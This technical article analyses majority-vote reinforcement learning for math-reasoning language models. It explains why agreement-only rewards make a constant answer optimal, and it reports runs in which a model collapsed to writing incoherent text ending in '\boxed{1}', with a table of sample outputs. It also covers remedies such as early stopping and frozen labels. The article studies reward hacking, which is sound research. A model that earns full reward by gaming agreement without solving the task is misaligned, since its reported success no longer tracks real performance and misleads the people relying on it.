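# Degenerate answers in language models trained to agree with their own majority vote

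## How training on a majority vote works

Majority-vote training is a method for improving a language model on problems that come without an answer key. The model attempts each problem many times, a program finds the most common final answer, and training makes the attempts that ended in that answer more probable. The method grew out of work on mathematical reasoning, where a solution may be long but ends in a short result that a program can compare with other results. It can raise accuracy a good deal, but in several published runs the model improved for a time and then began to give the same answer to nearly every question, while its training reward was at the maximum.

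### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to make well-rewarded outputs more probable. The model being trained is called the policy. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a distribution that depends on the text so far, so it defines a probability distribution over whole responses to any prompt. One complete response sampled from the policy is called a rollout. Two rollouts for the same prompt may contain different reasoning and reach different results.

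Math prompts usually ask the model to put its result inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame. A program extracts the contents of the box as the rollout's final answer and ignores the reasoning before it. In the ordinary form of the method, each prompt comes with a gold answer, a reference answer known to be correct. The gold reward is 1 if the final answer matches the gold answer and 0 if not, so raising the average gold reward raises accuracy.

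The algorithms update the model using each rollout's advantage, which is its reward relative to the other rollouts for the same prompt. In the simplest version, the advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's average reward. If seven of eight rollouts are right, a reward of 1 is only slightly above average, so each right rollout has little effect. The update multiplies each rollout's advantage by the direction in parameter space that would make that rollout more probable, and sums the results over the batch. A positive advantage makes a rollout more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing.

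Studies differ in how they compute advantages. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compares each rollout with the average of the others, while *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Both choices change the size of the advantages but not their signs. The studies differ more in how much data they use per training step, which is one update of the parameters from a batch of prompts. Shafayat and colleagues use 16 prompts with 32 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts. Wilson and colleagues use 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 4,096, and split them into two successive updates. Step counts from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

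Many set-ups also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving its output distribution away from the starting model's. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the known solution for a fixed reward, which multiplies the starting probability of every rewarded response by e^(1/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If rewarded responses start with half the probability, their share rises to 73% with β = 1. With β = 0.001, the coefficient that Shafayat and colleagues use, the multiplier is e^1000 and rewarded responses end up with practically all the probability. A single training step moves the policy only part of the way there, but a penalty this small hardly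 limits where a fixed reward would eventually take it. Wilson and colleagues use no KL penalty.

### Putting a vote in place of the gold answer

Majority-vote training uses the same procedure except for the answer that the program compares each rollout to. A training step in Self-Rewarded Training, the version by Shafayat and colleagues, works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample a group of rollouts for each from the current policy.
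2. Extract the final answer from every rollout.
3. For each prompt, count the final answers and take the most common one as the pseudo-label, the answer treated as correct in place of a gold answer.
4. Give each rollout the majority-vote reward: 1 if its final answer equals the pseudo-label, otherwise 0.
5. Compute the advantages and update the policy.

When a prompt comes up again, the updated policy votes afresh, so the pseudo-labels change as the policy does.

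The winning answer in a majority vote needs only a plurality. Wilson and colleagues recorded the votes of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, at the first step of training on a set of mathematics problems. On average, the most common answer made up 38% of the extracted answers, and it was correct for 34% of the prompts. They break ties in favour of the answer that appears first in the group.

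Some rollouts have no extractable answer, for instance because the response hit its length limit first. In Self-Rewarded Training these rollouts do not vote, and if none of a prompt's rollouts has an extractable answer, the program drops the prompt from the step. Wilson and colleagues also exclude such rollouts from the vote and give them a reward of 0. A policy can therefore gain reward by finishing its responses and boxing the result. In their run with gold rewards, the share of rollouts with an extractable answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps, and in one of their majority-vote runs it was 87% at step 10. Some of the early rise in accuracy may come from finishing and boxing more answers rather than from better mathematics. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the same warning about format in *Mind the Gap*, a study of how models improve on their own outputs.

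### One prompt with numbers

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates voting with a word problem. A family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and tips 20% of the total. How much do they spend? The answer is $108. Leaving out the appetizer gives $96, forgetting the tip gives $90, and tipping on the entrees alone gives $106. Two possible votes follow, each among eight rollouts that a policy produces for this prompt. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group average.

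| Case | Final answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | Gold reward | Advantage with gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct winner | 108 | 4 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| | 96 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| | 90 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| | 106 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong winner | 96 | 3 | 1 | +0.625 | 0 | −0.25 |
| | 108 | 2 | 0 | −0.375 | 1 | +0.75 |
| | 90 | 2 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.25 |
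| | 106 | 1 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.25 |

When 108 wins the vote, the average reward is 4/8 and the advantages are the same as if the answers had been scored against the gold answer.

When 96 wins with three votes, the average reward is 3/8. This prompt's contribution to the update now makes the three rollouts that left out the appetizer more probable and the two correct ones less probable. The rollouts ending in 90 and 106 still receive the correct reward, since they match neither the pseudo-label nor the gold answer. When the winning answer is wrong, the number of incorrect rewards is the winner's votes plus the votes for the correct answer, here five of eight. That number is small if the votes scatter widely.

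Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect a "Lucky Hit" in *TTRL*. On the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, their model's pseudo-labels were at first right for only 37% of prompts (the label accuracy), but 92% of the individual rewards were right (the reward accuracy), because the most common answer made up just 16.6% of all answers. A high reward accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the correct rewards are zeros for answers that were wrong anyway. The few incorrect rewards fall on the winning answer and the right answer, where they have the most influence on which of the two becomes more common.

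### Where the idea came from

Majority voting was first used to choose a language model's answers, without training the model on them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many worked solutions to a question and returned the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. With Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, accuracy on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K rose from 56.5% for a single answer, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, to 74.4% for a vote over 40 samples.

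Maj@k is the accuracy of the most common answer among k samples. Avg@k is the average accuracy of the individual samples, which estimates how often a single rollout is right. Majority-vote training makes sense when maj@k is higher than avg@k, because the policy can then learn to give in one attempt the answers it previously reached only by voting.

Song and colleagues generalize this condition as the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of a model's responses after reweighting them by a verifier's scores, minus their accuracy before. One round of training improves the model by at least this gap, minus whatever is lost in teaching the model to imitate the reweighted responses. Shafayat and colleagues use the majority vote as the verifier. Keeping only the rollouts that match the winning answer gives a set with the same accuracy as that answer, so the gap is maj@k minus avg@k.

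The gap does not always exist. Wang and colleagues found that voting made almost no difference for UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, on a task of tracking coin flips, where it scored 50.4% without the vote and 50.5% with it. A vote over many samples finds the right answer only if the model already gives that answer more often than any single wrong one. Wilson and colleagues found that their untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, a standard test set. The gap can also disappear during training. In experiments by Song and colleagues, it shrank to about zero within a handful of rounds of self-improvement, at a rate that did not depend on the model's capacity, and the responses became less varied. Their verifiers were mostly prompts asking the model to grade its own responses, so the finding applies to voting only by analogy.

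Later in 2022, Huang and colleagues used the vote to select training data. They sampled 32 solutions per question from a 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, kept those that reached the most common answer, which they noted was "not necessarily a correct answer", and fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. Single-solution accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, nearly the level of the original vote, and voting with the new model reached 82.1%. They had reason to trust the labels because, on the GSM8K training questions, the most common answer was right more often when its share of the vote was larger. When it was wrong, it therefore tended to add few solutions to the training data. They also found that voting with the trained model worked best at a higher sampling temperature, which makes sampling more random, and they attributed this to training having narrowed the range of the model's outputs.

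The reinforcement-learning versions followed in the spring of 2025. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (Zuo and colleagues, April) trains on the unlabelled test questions themselves, while Self-Rewarded Training (Shafayat and colleagues, May) mostly uses ordinary training sets. Both papers reported large early gains, and Self-Rewarded Training also reported a breakdown. The newer methods differ from the earlier fine-tuning in two ways. Huang and colleagues took their labels from the original model and left them fixed, whereas the newer methods take labels from a policy that earlier labels have already changed. Fine-tuning also discards the losing solutions, while reinforcement learning gives them negative advantages, which makes them rarer.

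Recent measurements fit the expectation that training mostly raises the accuracy of single answers towards that of the majority vote. Wilson and colleagues found that 20 steps of majority-vote training raised single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points and the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples (maj@64) by 2.6. Training with rewards based on the correct answers raised them by 26.2 and 9.9 points. Majority-vote training produced about 90% of that gain in single-sample accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in maj@64.

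### Wrong consensus, constant answer and collapse

Three terms describe different things that can go wrong. A wrong consensus is agreement on an incorrect answer to one prompt, such as when every rollout for the restaurant problem ends in 96. The same policy may agree on a different wrong answer to the next problem, or on the right one. A constant answer is one final answer given to nearly every prompt, such as 1 for the restaurant bill, a person's age, and the area of a triangle. Collapse is a lasting fall in accuracy during training while the majority-vote reward stays high or rises.

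Training on a wrong consensus does not always lead to collapse. He et al. trained a model only on 32 prompts for which its most common answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every pseudo-label was wrong and the rollouts were converging on the wrong answers, but accuracy on two separate sets of competition problems had risen.

A model can collapse without giving the same answer to every problem. When He and colleagues trained on about 17,000 problems, test accuracy rose and then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They call the early part of this decline gradual degradation. During this period the pseudo-labels kept much of their accuracy, which could not happen if the model were giving every problem the same answer.

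Giving the same answer to every question lowers accuracy on any varied set of questions, since few of them share an answer. But the majority-vote reward measures only agreement, so eight rollouts that all answer 108 each receive a reward of 1, as do eight that all answer 96 or all answer 1.

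## Why a vote cannot mark down an answer that every sample shares

Shafayat and colleagues concluded that, because the majority-vote reward measures only agreement, giving the same response to every input is an optimal policy. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) remarked in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit the vote by answering "0" to every math problem. Both remarks rest on a short argument that proves less than it may seem to.

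### Renaming the answers

If the final answers to a prompt are renamed throughout, for instance by swapping 96 and 1, the groups of rollouts that share an answer keep their sizes. The largest group is still the largest, so every rollout keeps its majority-vote reward. This holds even if ties go to the answer that appears first, because renaming doesn't change the order. The gold reward can change, because the gold answer stays fixed when the rollouts' answers are renamed. If the gold answer is 108, a renaming that turns 108 into 1 makes correct rollouts incorrect.

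Renaming the answers leaves the vote reward unchanged, even if the renaming differs from prompt to prompt. If a policy always answers correctly, swapping the correct answer with 1 on every prompt produces a policy that always answers 1 and earns exactly the same vote reward. Correctness can therefore influence majority-vote training only through the policy, to the extent that right answers are more common among its rollouts than any single wrong one. The reward does not maintain that condition as training changes the policy.

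The table compares three policies on four prompts: the restaurant bill from the previous section, the number of positive perfect squares below 100, the remainder when 2^10 is divided by 3, and the product of 17 and 3. In every rollout, each policy gives the answer shown.

| Policy | Bill | Squares | Remainder | Product | Average vote reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 108 | 9 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 1 |
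| A different wrong answer per prompt | 96 | 10 | 2 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Under gold rewards, a constant answer is rewarded only on the prompts where it happens to be right. On multiple-choice questions whose correct answers are split evenly among four letters, always giving the same letter scores 25%. On AIME, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a constant answer is right on very few problems.

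With many rollouts, the expected vote reward for a prompt is close to the probability of the policy's most probable answer, and it reaches 1 when the policy always gives that answer. Any policy that gives one fixed answer to each prompt is therefore optimal, however much the reasoning before the answer varies. The identical responses that Shafayat and colleagues describe are a special case, since the reward requires agreement only on the final answer and only among responses to the same prompt.

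### Advantages at and near unanimity

When all the rollouts for a prompt agree, each gets a reward of 1, which is also the average, so every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the update. This is harmless if the shared answer is right, but if it is wrong, the vote provides no gradient towards the correct answer.

Gold rewards also give zero advantages when every rollout is wrong, because all the rewards are 0. The two kinds of reward have different effects once one rollout is correct. Suppose seven of eight rollouts answer 1 to the restaurant problem and the eighth gives the correct answer, 108. With gold rewards, the average reward is 1/8, so the correct rollout has an advantage of +0.875 and the others have −0.125. With the vote, the average is 7/8 and the signs are reversed, so the correct rollout has an advantage of −0.875 and the others have +0.125. The vote therefore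 pushes a policy that is close to a wrong consensus further towards it, and the push stops only when every rollout agrees.

Many studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If a share v of the rollouts gives the majority answer, each of those has an advantage of √((1−v)/v), and each dissenting rollout has −√(v/(1−v)). *JURY-RL* (2026), which proposes an alternative reward, points out that as v approaches 1, the majority's advantage vanishes while the penalty on each dissenter grows without limit, and links this to a loss of variety in the policy's output. In a finite group, the penalty has a limit. A lone dissenter has an advantage of −2.6 among eight rollouts and −5.6 among 32. Dissenters also become rare faster than their individual penalty grows, so the total penalty on them falls as agreement increases.

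*Co-RL* (2026), a paper on training several models together, analyses the simplest case, in which the policy chooses between one correct and one incorrect answer. On average, the vote raises the probability p of the correct answer if p is above one half and lowers it if p is below, and p cannot settle between 0 and 1. The equation for p is symmetric, so swapping the two answers only reverses the direction in which p changes. The paper calls such dynamics self-confirming.

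### The price of drift

A KL penalty changes the objective and could in principle remove the advantage of giving a constant answer. Shafayat and colleagues subtract the KL divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β of 0.001, from the reward. The divergence, measured in nats, is the average over the policy's responses of the natural logarithm of each response's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training.

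Suppose that the vote reward averages 0.6 and the policy could raise it to 1. The gain of 0.4 would offset the penalty on 0.4/0.001 = 400 nats of drift per response. Shafayat and colleagues limit responses to 3,072 tokens, so even the longest response could drift by 0.13 nats per token. A 20-token response could drift by 20 nats per token, which is enough for the policy to produce tokens to which the starting model gave a probability of about two in a billion.

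Moving to a constant answer can incur a much smaller penalty. If the starting model ends its response in 1 with probability q, the policy that always ends in 1 with the smallest divergence from the starting model keeps the responses that already ended in 1, in the same relative proportions, and drops the rest. Its divergence is ln(1/q). Even if the starting model gave that answer only once in a million rollouts, the divergence would be 13.8 nats and the penalty 0.014.

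The KL penalty does distinguish between policies that receive the same vote reward. Making an answer unanimous when it already has 60% of the probability adds a KL divergence of only 0.5 nats, so the penalised objective is about 0.013 higher than for agreement on an answer that started at one in a million. The constant answer is optimal only for the vote reward without a KL penalty, since any such penalty favours answers that were already common. But the 0.013 difference is small next to the 0.4 gained from either kind of agreement.

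The penalty would outweigh the gain of 0.4 only if β exceeded 0.4/13.8, or about 0.03, which is 30 times the value that Shafayat and colleagues used. If the constant answer started with a probability of one in a hundred, β would have to exceed 0.09. These thresholds compare the constant answer with leaving the model unchanged.

A coefficient of that size would also limit useful learning, because the penalty applies whether or not a change is an improvement. With β at 0.03, a change that raises the reward from 0.6 to 1 is worthwhile only if it stays within about 13 nats, or 0.013 nats per token over a 1,000-token solution. Sharpening an existing majority answer could stay within that limit, at least in theory. Learning to work in a different way, with more checking or a different layout, changes many tokens and could easily exceed it.

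He and colleagues tested a penalty coefficient of 0.005, at which a reward gain of 0.4 offsets the penalty for 80 nats. The penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more variable. They suggest that the reward and the penalty pull in opposite directions and that the optimisation oscillates between them, but the penalty's small size is enough to explain the short delay. Zhang and colleagues started with a coefficient of 0.0001, at which the same gain offsets the penalty for 4,000 nats.

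The penalty still acts after the vote becomes unanimous, since some rollouts may have drifted further than others. But with a coefficient of 0.001, it is too weak to bring back a lost answer. In the runs by Shafayat and colleagues, a single rollout that disagrees with the other 31 gets a vote reward of 0, while the others average 1. Its advantage can be positive only if it has drifted at least 1,000 nats less than the others.

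### Two convergence results for a single prompt

Two papers prove that training reaches an optimum. In Proposition 1, Zhang and colleagues state that, for a single prompt, gradient ascent on the vote reward drives the probability of the policy's most probable answer, y*, to 1. If y* is wrong, the result is reward hacking, meaning the policy earns reward without doing the intended task.

The proof treats the KL coefficient as too small to matter and simplifies the language model to a table with a separate adjustable number for every possible output to every prompt. Only y* earns a reward, so each update raises its log-probability. That log-probability cannot exceed 0, the logarithm of 1, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it converges to 0.

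The last step has a gap, because a rising sequence can level off below its ceiling, but the gap is easy to close. If p is the probability of y* and η the learning rate, each update in the table raises the log-probability by at least about ηp(1−p)², so p cannot level off below 1. The assumption that y* wins every vote matters more, because with a small group of rollouts, another answer will sometimes win and receive the reward.

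He and colleagues make that assumption explicit in their Theorem 1. Here p is the total probability of the responses that end in the majority answer. If the policy reached the optimum for the current reward, p would rise to αp/(1 + (α−1)p), where α = e^(1/β). A real update covers only part of the distance. The theorem has two assumptions:

- **A1, majority stability:** the majority answer is the same at every step as it was at the first.
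- **A2, effective learning:** every step raises p. In the proof, this becomes the stronger requirement that every step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum.

Under these assumptions, p converges to 1 geometrically, so each step removes at least a roughly constant share of the remaining gap. The policy ends up as the starting policy restricted to responses that give the initial majority answer. The theorem puts the rate at e^(−1/β), but the proof supports that figure only if every update reaches the optimum. If β is small and each update covers a tenth of the distance to the optimum, each step leaves about nine tenths of the gap. An answer that began with 38% of the probability would then have 78% after ten steps and 99.7% after 50.

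The theorem also uses a KL penalty relative to the previous step's policy, so each step multiplies the odds of the majority answer again. With a penalty relative to the original model, p would stop short of 1, but at β = 0.001 the gap would be too small to notice.

Geometric convergence depends on A2, which some update rules do not satisfy. In the table that Zhang and colleagues use, the gap closes at a rate proportional to its square, so progress slows as the policy approaches unanimity. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models majority-vote training on a fixed set of answers as a race between the leading ones. It also finds a direction in which the probability of the trailing answers decays only as a power of time. Convergence is slower in these cases, but the leading answer still ends with practically all the probability.

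He and colleagues checked the theorem by training on single MATH-500 problems, with 1,024 rollouts per step. On four problems, the majority answer never changed. Its share started between 7% and 15%, rose at each of the first ten steps, and reached between 98.5% and 99.8% by step 50. From step 20 onwards, each step closed about a tenth of the remaining gap to 100%, which is close to geometric convergence.

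That is good evidence for A1 with 1,024 rollouts, but He and colleagues normally train with eight. They say eight gives reasonable stability, which is doubtful when the votes scatter this widely. One of the four majority answers began with a share of 12.7%. An answer with that share has a 73% chance of appearing at most once in a group of eight, so another answer would often win or tie. Their argument that the leader stays ahead because its probability keeps rising also assumes the leader keeps winning the votes.

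Even training on a single problem can change the model's preferred answer. In a related experiment, He et al. trained separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, with eight rollouts each, and rewarded the model's confidence in its response instead of using a vote. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of an answer without changing whether its most probable response was right. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. Because the reward was different, the experiment does not test A1 directly, but it suggests that the assumption is usually a good approximation and sometimes fails.

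### From one prompt to many

Neither result predicts that different prompts will come to share an answer. In Proposition 1, prompts cannot influence each other because each has its own entries in the table. Theorem 1 covers only one prompt. Applied to many prompts separately, it predicts many different answers. If the votes on the restaurant bill and the perfect squares start with majorities for 108 and 9, they end unanimous for those answers. A policy that ends up answering 1 to both must have changed its majority answer on each, which A1 rules out.

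Theorem 1 does not predict a fall in average accuracy either, as long as the vote is initially more accurate than a single rollout. Under the theorem, prompts with a correct initial majority end at 100% and the others at 0%, so accuracy on the training prompts rises to the initial accuracy of the vote and stays there. For the prompts on which Wilson and colleagues recorded the first votes, that would be 34%. The mismatch between the model's confidence and correctness, to which He and colleagues attribute collapse, explains why the policy becomes certain of wrong answers to particular prompts, but by itself it does not explain why accuracy rises and later falls.

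A check by He and colleagues shows that training on one prompt can affect answers to others. They sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the rewards according to those first votes, and then made 1,024 updates, each from a small part of the data. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. They present this as confirmation that a policy can reach the optimum for a fixed reward. Yet at that optimum each prompt keeps its initial majority answer, and a policy that gave its old majority answers to the competition problems would probably still get some of them right. The fall to zero must have come largely from effects that the single-prompt formula leaves out.

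Similarly, the optimality argument proves only that a constant answer is one of many optima. With four prompts and 1,000 possible answers, there are 10^12 ways to assign an answer to each prompt, and all of them earn the maximum vote reward. One of these assignments is correct on every prompt, and 1,000 give the same answer to every prompt. If training picked an optimum at random, it would pick a constant answer one time in a billion, and far less often with thousands of prompts. Zero advantages explain why a policy stays at a constant answer once it gets there, but the advantages are also zero at the other optima.

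A full explanation has to cover why majorities change on prompts that began with other answers, why they change to the same answer, and why this happens after a period of real improvement. The model's shared parameters may explain this, since an update that makes the answer 1 more probable on one prompt can make it more probable on others. Wilson and colleagues find that wrong labels matter only to the extent that their errors push the parameters in a common direction across prompts.

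A constant answer also works on prompts the policy has never seen, an advantage that counting the optima does not capture. Settling on 96 for the restaurant bill does not help a policy with the next problem, but always boxing 1 earns the full reward there too. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a steady supply of new prompts pushes the policy towards this simple strategy, especially when agreeing is easier to learn than solving the problems. If they are right, the risk of a constant answer should depend on the number and difficulty of the training problems, even though the vote reward always has the same set of optima.

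## Competition mathematics: a model that answered 1 to every problem

Shafayat and colleagues based that conjecture on a collapse in their own experiments. On competition mathematics, Self-Rewarded Training roughly doubled their model's accuracy within a few hundred steps. Then accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward jumped, and the model eventually gave 1 as its final answer to every problem. They repeated the training on other problem sets and with a larger model, and tried three remedies.

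### Models, problems and tests

Most of the experiments start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters that Alibaba built for mathematics. It can handle 4,096 tokens at a time, of which Shafayat and colleagues reserve 1,024 for the prompt. In both training and testing, they sample at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

They train with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others. If 12 of a prompt's 32 rollouts give the winning answer, each of those 12 has an advantage of 1 − 11/31, or +0.65, and each of the other 20 has 0 − 12/31, or −0.39. They chose RLOO for its simplicity, since it needs no second network to predict rewards. Their reward would also work with other algorithms. The learning rate is 10^−6. The vote requires no extra sampling, because training with gold rewards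 uses just as many rollouts.

They train separately on three sets of problems. DAPO has 17,398 problems, mostly from Art of Problem Solving, a website where students prepare for competitions. MATH-12k has 12,000 from the collection that also supplied MATH-500. The AIME set has 919 problems from 1983 to 2023. At 16 prompts per step, one pass takes about 1,087 steps on DAPO, 750 on MATH-12k and 57 on AIME.

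They measure progress on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), all kept out of the training data. They sample 32 responses to each problem, compute the average accuracy on each test (avg@32), and average the three results. For comparison, they run the same algorithm with gold rewards.

### Accuracy before the peak

Majority-vote training about doubled the model's peak accuracy over that of the untrained model on each of the three training sets. With MATH-12k and AIME, it matched the peak accuracy of training with gold rewards, within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, the two runs improved at a similar rate at first, but the majority-vote run reached 75% of the gold-trained model's final performance. If the vote doubled accuracy on DAPO, gold rewards must have multiplied it by about 2.7, so the vote produced about 60% of the improvement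 that gold rewards did.

Part of the doubling probably comes from the model finishing more responses rather than from better mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues print three responses by the untrained model, and two of them ran out of tokens mid-word. This affects the comparison with the untrained model more than the comparison between the two kinds of reward, because gold rewards also encourage the model to finish.

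The majority-vote run on DAPO also looks better when judged at its peak. Someone who trained for a fixed 1,200 steps without checking accuracy during training would have ended up with a useless model.

### The collapse on DAPO

Accuracy peaked between about step 400 and step 600 and then fell on all three tests, while the run with gold rewards kept improving gradually. By step 600 the majority-vote run had used 9,600 prompts, a little over half of DAPO. The version of DAPO that Shafayat and colleagues released contains no duplicates, so the peak came before the model had gone through all the problems once.

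The convergence results for a single prompt cannot explain this collapse, because they depend on repeated votes on the same prompt, and each prompt gets only one vote during the first pass through the DAPO dataset. During that pass, the policy's answer to a new problem could change only because updates on other problems had changed the parameters they share.

The average majority-vote reward rose suddenly at about the time accuracy began to fall. During the first pass, this reward measures agreement on problems that the policy has not trained on before. Accuracy could not have fallen so far unless the majority answers themselves had become worse. If the policy had only given its usual majority answers more often, agreement would still have risen, but the accuracy of single answers would have moved up toward that of the vote, which was higher.

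The KL divergence from the starting model also rose sharply when accuracy began to fall. Shafayat and colleagues estimate the divergence from each piece of sampled text as r − 1 − ln r, where r is the text's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current policy. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, and its average over many samples is the KL divergence. For text that has become 100 times more probable, r is 0.01 and the estimate is about 3.6 nats.

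### What the collapsed model wrote

After 1,200 steps, early in the second pass through DAPO, the model's responses consisted of a few incoherent tokens and \boxed{1}. The table shows the three examples Shafayat and colleagues give, with the correct answers added.

| Problem | Correct answer | Untrained model | After 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5? | 8 | Starts a sound solution and breaks off | espionage— \boxed{1} |
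| 2³ − 1³ + 4³ − 3³ + … + 18³ − 17³ | 3159 | Writes code and boxes 4046 | drained, \boxed{1} Zac MemoryStream |
| In which bases b above 9 does 17 divide 97? | 21 and 49 | Sets up an equation, starts to write code and breaks off | -/////\boxed{1} |

None of the six responses is correct, but the untrained model's responses address the problems, while the trained model's are unrelated to them. The untrained model's first response shows that the square root must be a multiple of 5 no larger than 44, and the only step left was to count the eight that qualify.

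The majority vote explains why the model answers 1, but not why its text is incoherent. A rollout earns the same reward whether \boxed{1} follows a page of algebra or the word "espionage", so the reward doesn't push the policy toward either. Only the KL penalty pushes it toward ordinary language, and the penalty's coefficient of 0.001 is too small to keep the text coherent.

The policy that always gives the same answer at the lowest KL penalty would still write ordinary mathematics, so training found a different optimum for the majority vote. Short responses have the practical advantage of never reaching the token limit, so a program can always extract an answer from them.

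As the model collapsed, its final answers became uniform, but the text before them became close to random because the reward did not depend on its content. Shafayat and colleagues describe the tokens in this text as having very high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. A check for falling entropy over the whole response would therefore have missed the collapse, but counting the most common final answers across different problems would have found it.

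Shafayat and colleagues do not explain why the shared answer was 1. A common answer has an advantage at the start, because it wins more votes by chance and the model has to drift less from its original state to settle on it. The number 1 is plausibly such an answer, but the run does not show whether a different random seed would have led to 0 or 2.

### Other problem sets and a larger model

To check that the results did not depend on one model, Shafayat and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3-14B-Base, which has twice as many parameters and different pretraining. They chose the base version because it had no additional training on reasoning tasks. The table shows the results for both models, including those from a subset of DAPO used as a remedy. The steps per pass are the number of problems divided by the usual 16 prompts per step.

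| Training set | Problems | Steps per pass | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 17,398 | 1,087 | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse | Collapse |
| MATH-12k | 12,000 | 750 | Matched gold rewards, but collapsed when training went beyond two passes | Stable |
| AIME 1983–2023 | 919 | 57 | Similar to gold rewards or better over ten passes | Mixed |
| Easiest third of DAPO | about 5,800 | about 362 | No collapse in three passes | No collapse |

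The larger model's collapse on DAPO makes it unlikely that a peculiarity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B caused the failure. But both models come from the same family, and the printed examples of a constant answer come only from the smaller one. For the larger model, the reported evidence is a fall in accuracy, which could happen without a constant answer.

The evidence for the collapse is weaker on MATH-12k than on DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues state that accuracy fell noticeably when they trained for more than two passes over the data (about 1,500 steps). Yet in their separate results for each test, the MATH-12k run gained about as much as the run with gold rewards on all four test sets, including MATH-500. The collapse presumably came after the period those results cover, and they do not show what the model wrote after it.

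If the statement is right, the run on MATH-12k lasted at least two and a half times as many steps before collapsing as the run on DAPO took to peak. It also shows that matching gold rewards for a thousand steps does not guarantee stability. The run on AIME lasted ten passes, but the set is so small that this was only about 575 steps, when the same model was just reaching its peak on DAPO.

### Stopping at the peak

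The simplest remedy is early stopping, which leaves the reward unchanged and ends the run before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the gold answers to track accuracy on them during training. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on these problems was also close to the model's best on the other tests.

Early stopping works because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on the different tests. If accuracy on AIME had kept rising after it began to fall on DAPO, the stopping point would have depended heavily on the choice of validation problems. The shared peak is consistent with a policy that learns to box 1 regardless of the question, which would lower accuracy on all the tests at the same time.

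A sample of 174 problems is also large enough to detect a collapse, though too small to locate the exact peak in accuracy. With one response per problem, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 3.8 percentage points. Sampling several responses per problem, and using the same problems at every check, makes comparisons between training steps more precise.

The main drawback of early stopping is that it needs some gold answers. Shafayat and colleagues justify self-training partly by the prospect of using it on problems whose solutions humans do not know, and those problems would have no validation set. One could validate on easier problems instead, and the agreement between the tests gives some support for doing so. But all the tests used competition problems with short answers, and the largest difference in difficulty between them is small compared with the difference between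 a competition problem and an open research question.

The jumps in reward and KL divergence can be detected without gold answers. In the DAPO run they coincided with the start of the decline, so someone watching them could have stopped training near the peak and gone back to a slightly earlier checkpoint. This warning may not work in general, because the reward also rises during successful training and a slow decline might come without a sudden jump.

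Stopping early also limits how much the model can learn. On DAPO, the run with gold rewards was still improving when the majority-vote run peaked, so stopping there leaves the majority-vote model behind what training with gold rewards can reach.

### Labels from the untrained model

A second remedy is to generate all the pseudo-labels before training. Shafayat and colleagues sampled solutions from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B, stored the majority answer to each problem, and trained the model on those answers. Training was much more stable than with continually updated votes, and accuracy was comparable.

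Freezing the labels at the original model's majority answers removes most of the reward for a constant answer. A policy that always answers 1 is then rewarded only on prompts where the original majority answer was 1. If those make up 3% of the prompts, its average reward is 0.03.

When the policy gives almost every problem the same answer, a frozen label has the same effect as a gold answer. If the frozen label for the restaurant bill problem is 108, the update reinforces a lone rollout that ends in 108, whereas training on the policy's current majority vote would penalise it. Frozen labels therefore push the policy away from the constant answer as long as some rollouts still reach the frozen label.

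Freezing the labels does not correct them, so a policy that fits them perfectly is only as accurate on the training problems as the original model's vote. But it does prevent a wrong label for one problem from causing wrong labels for others, as it could when the policy sets its own labels.

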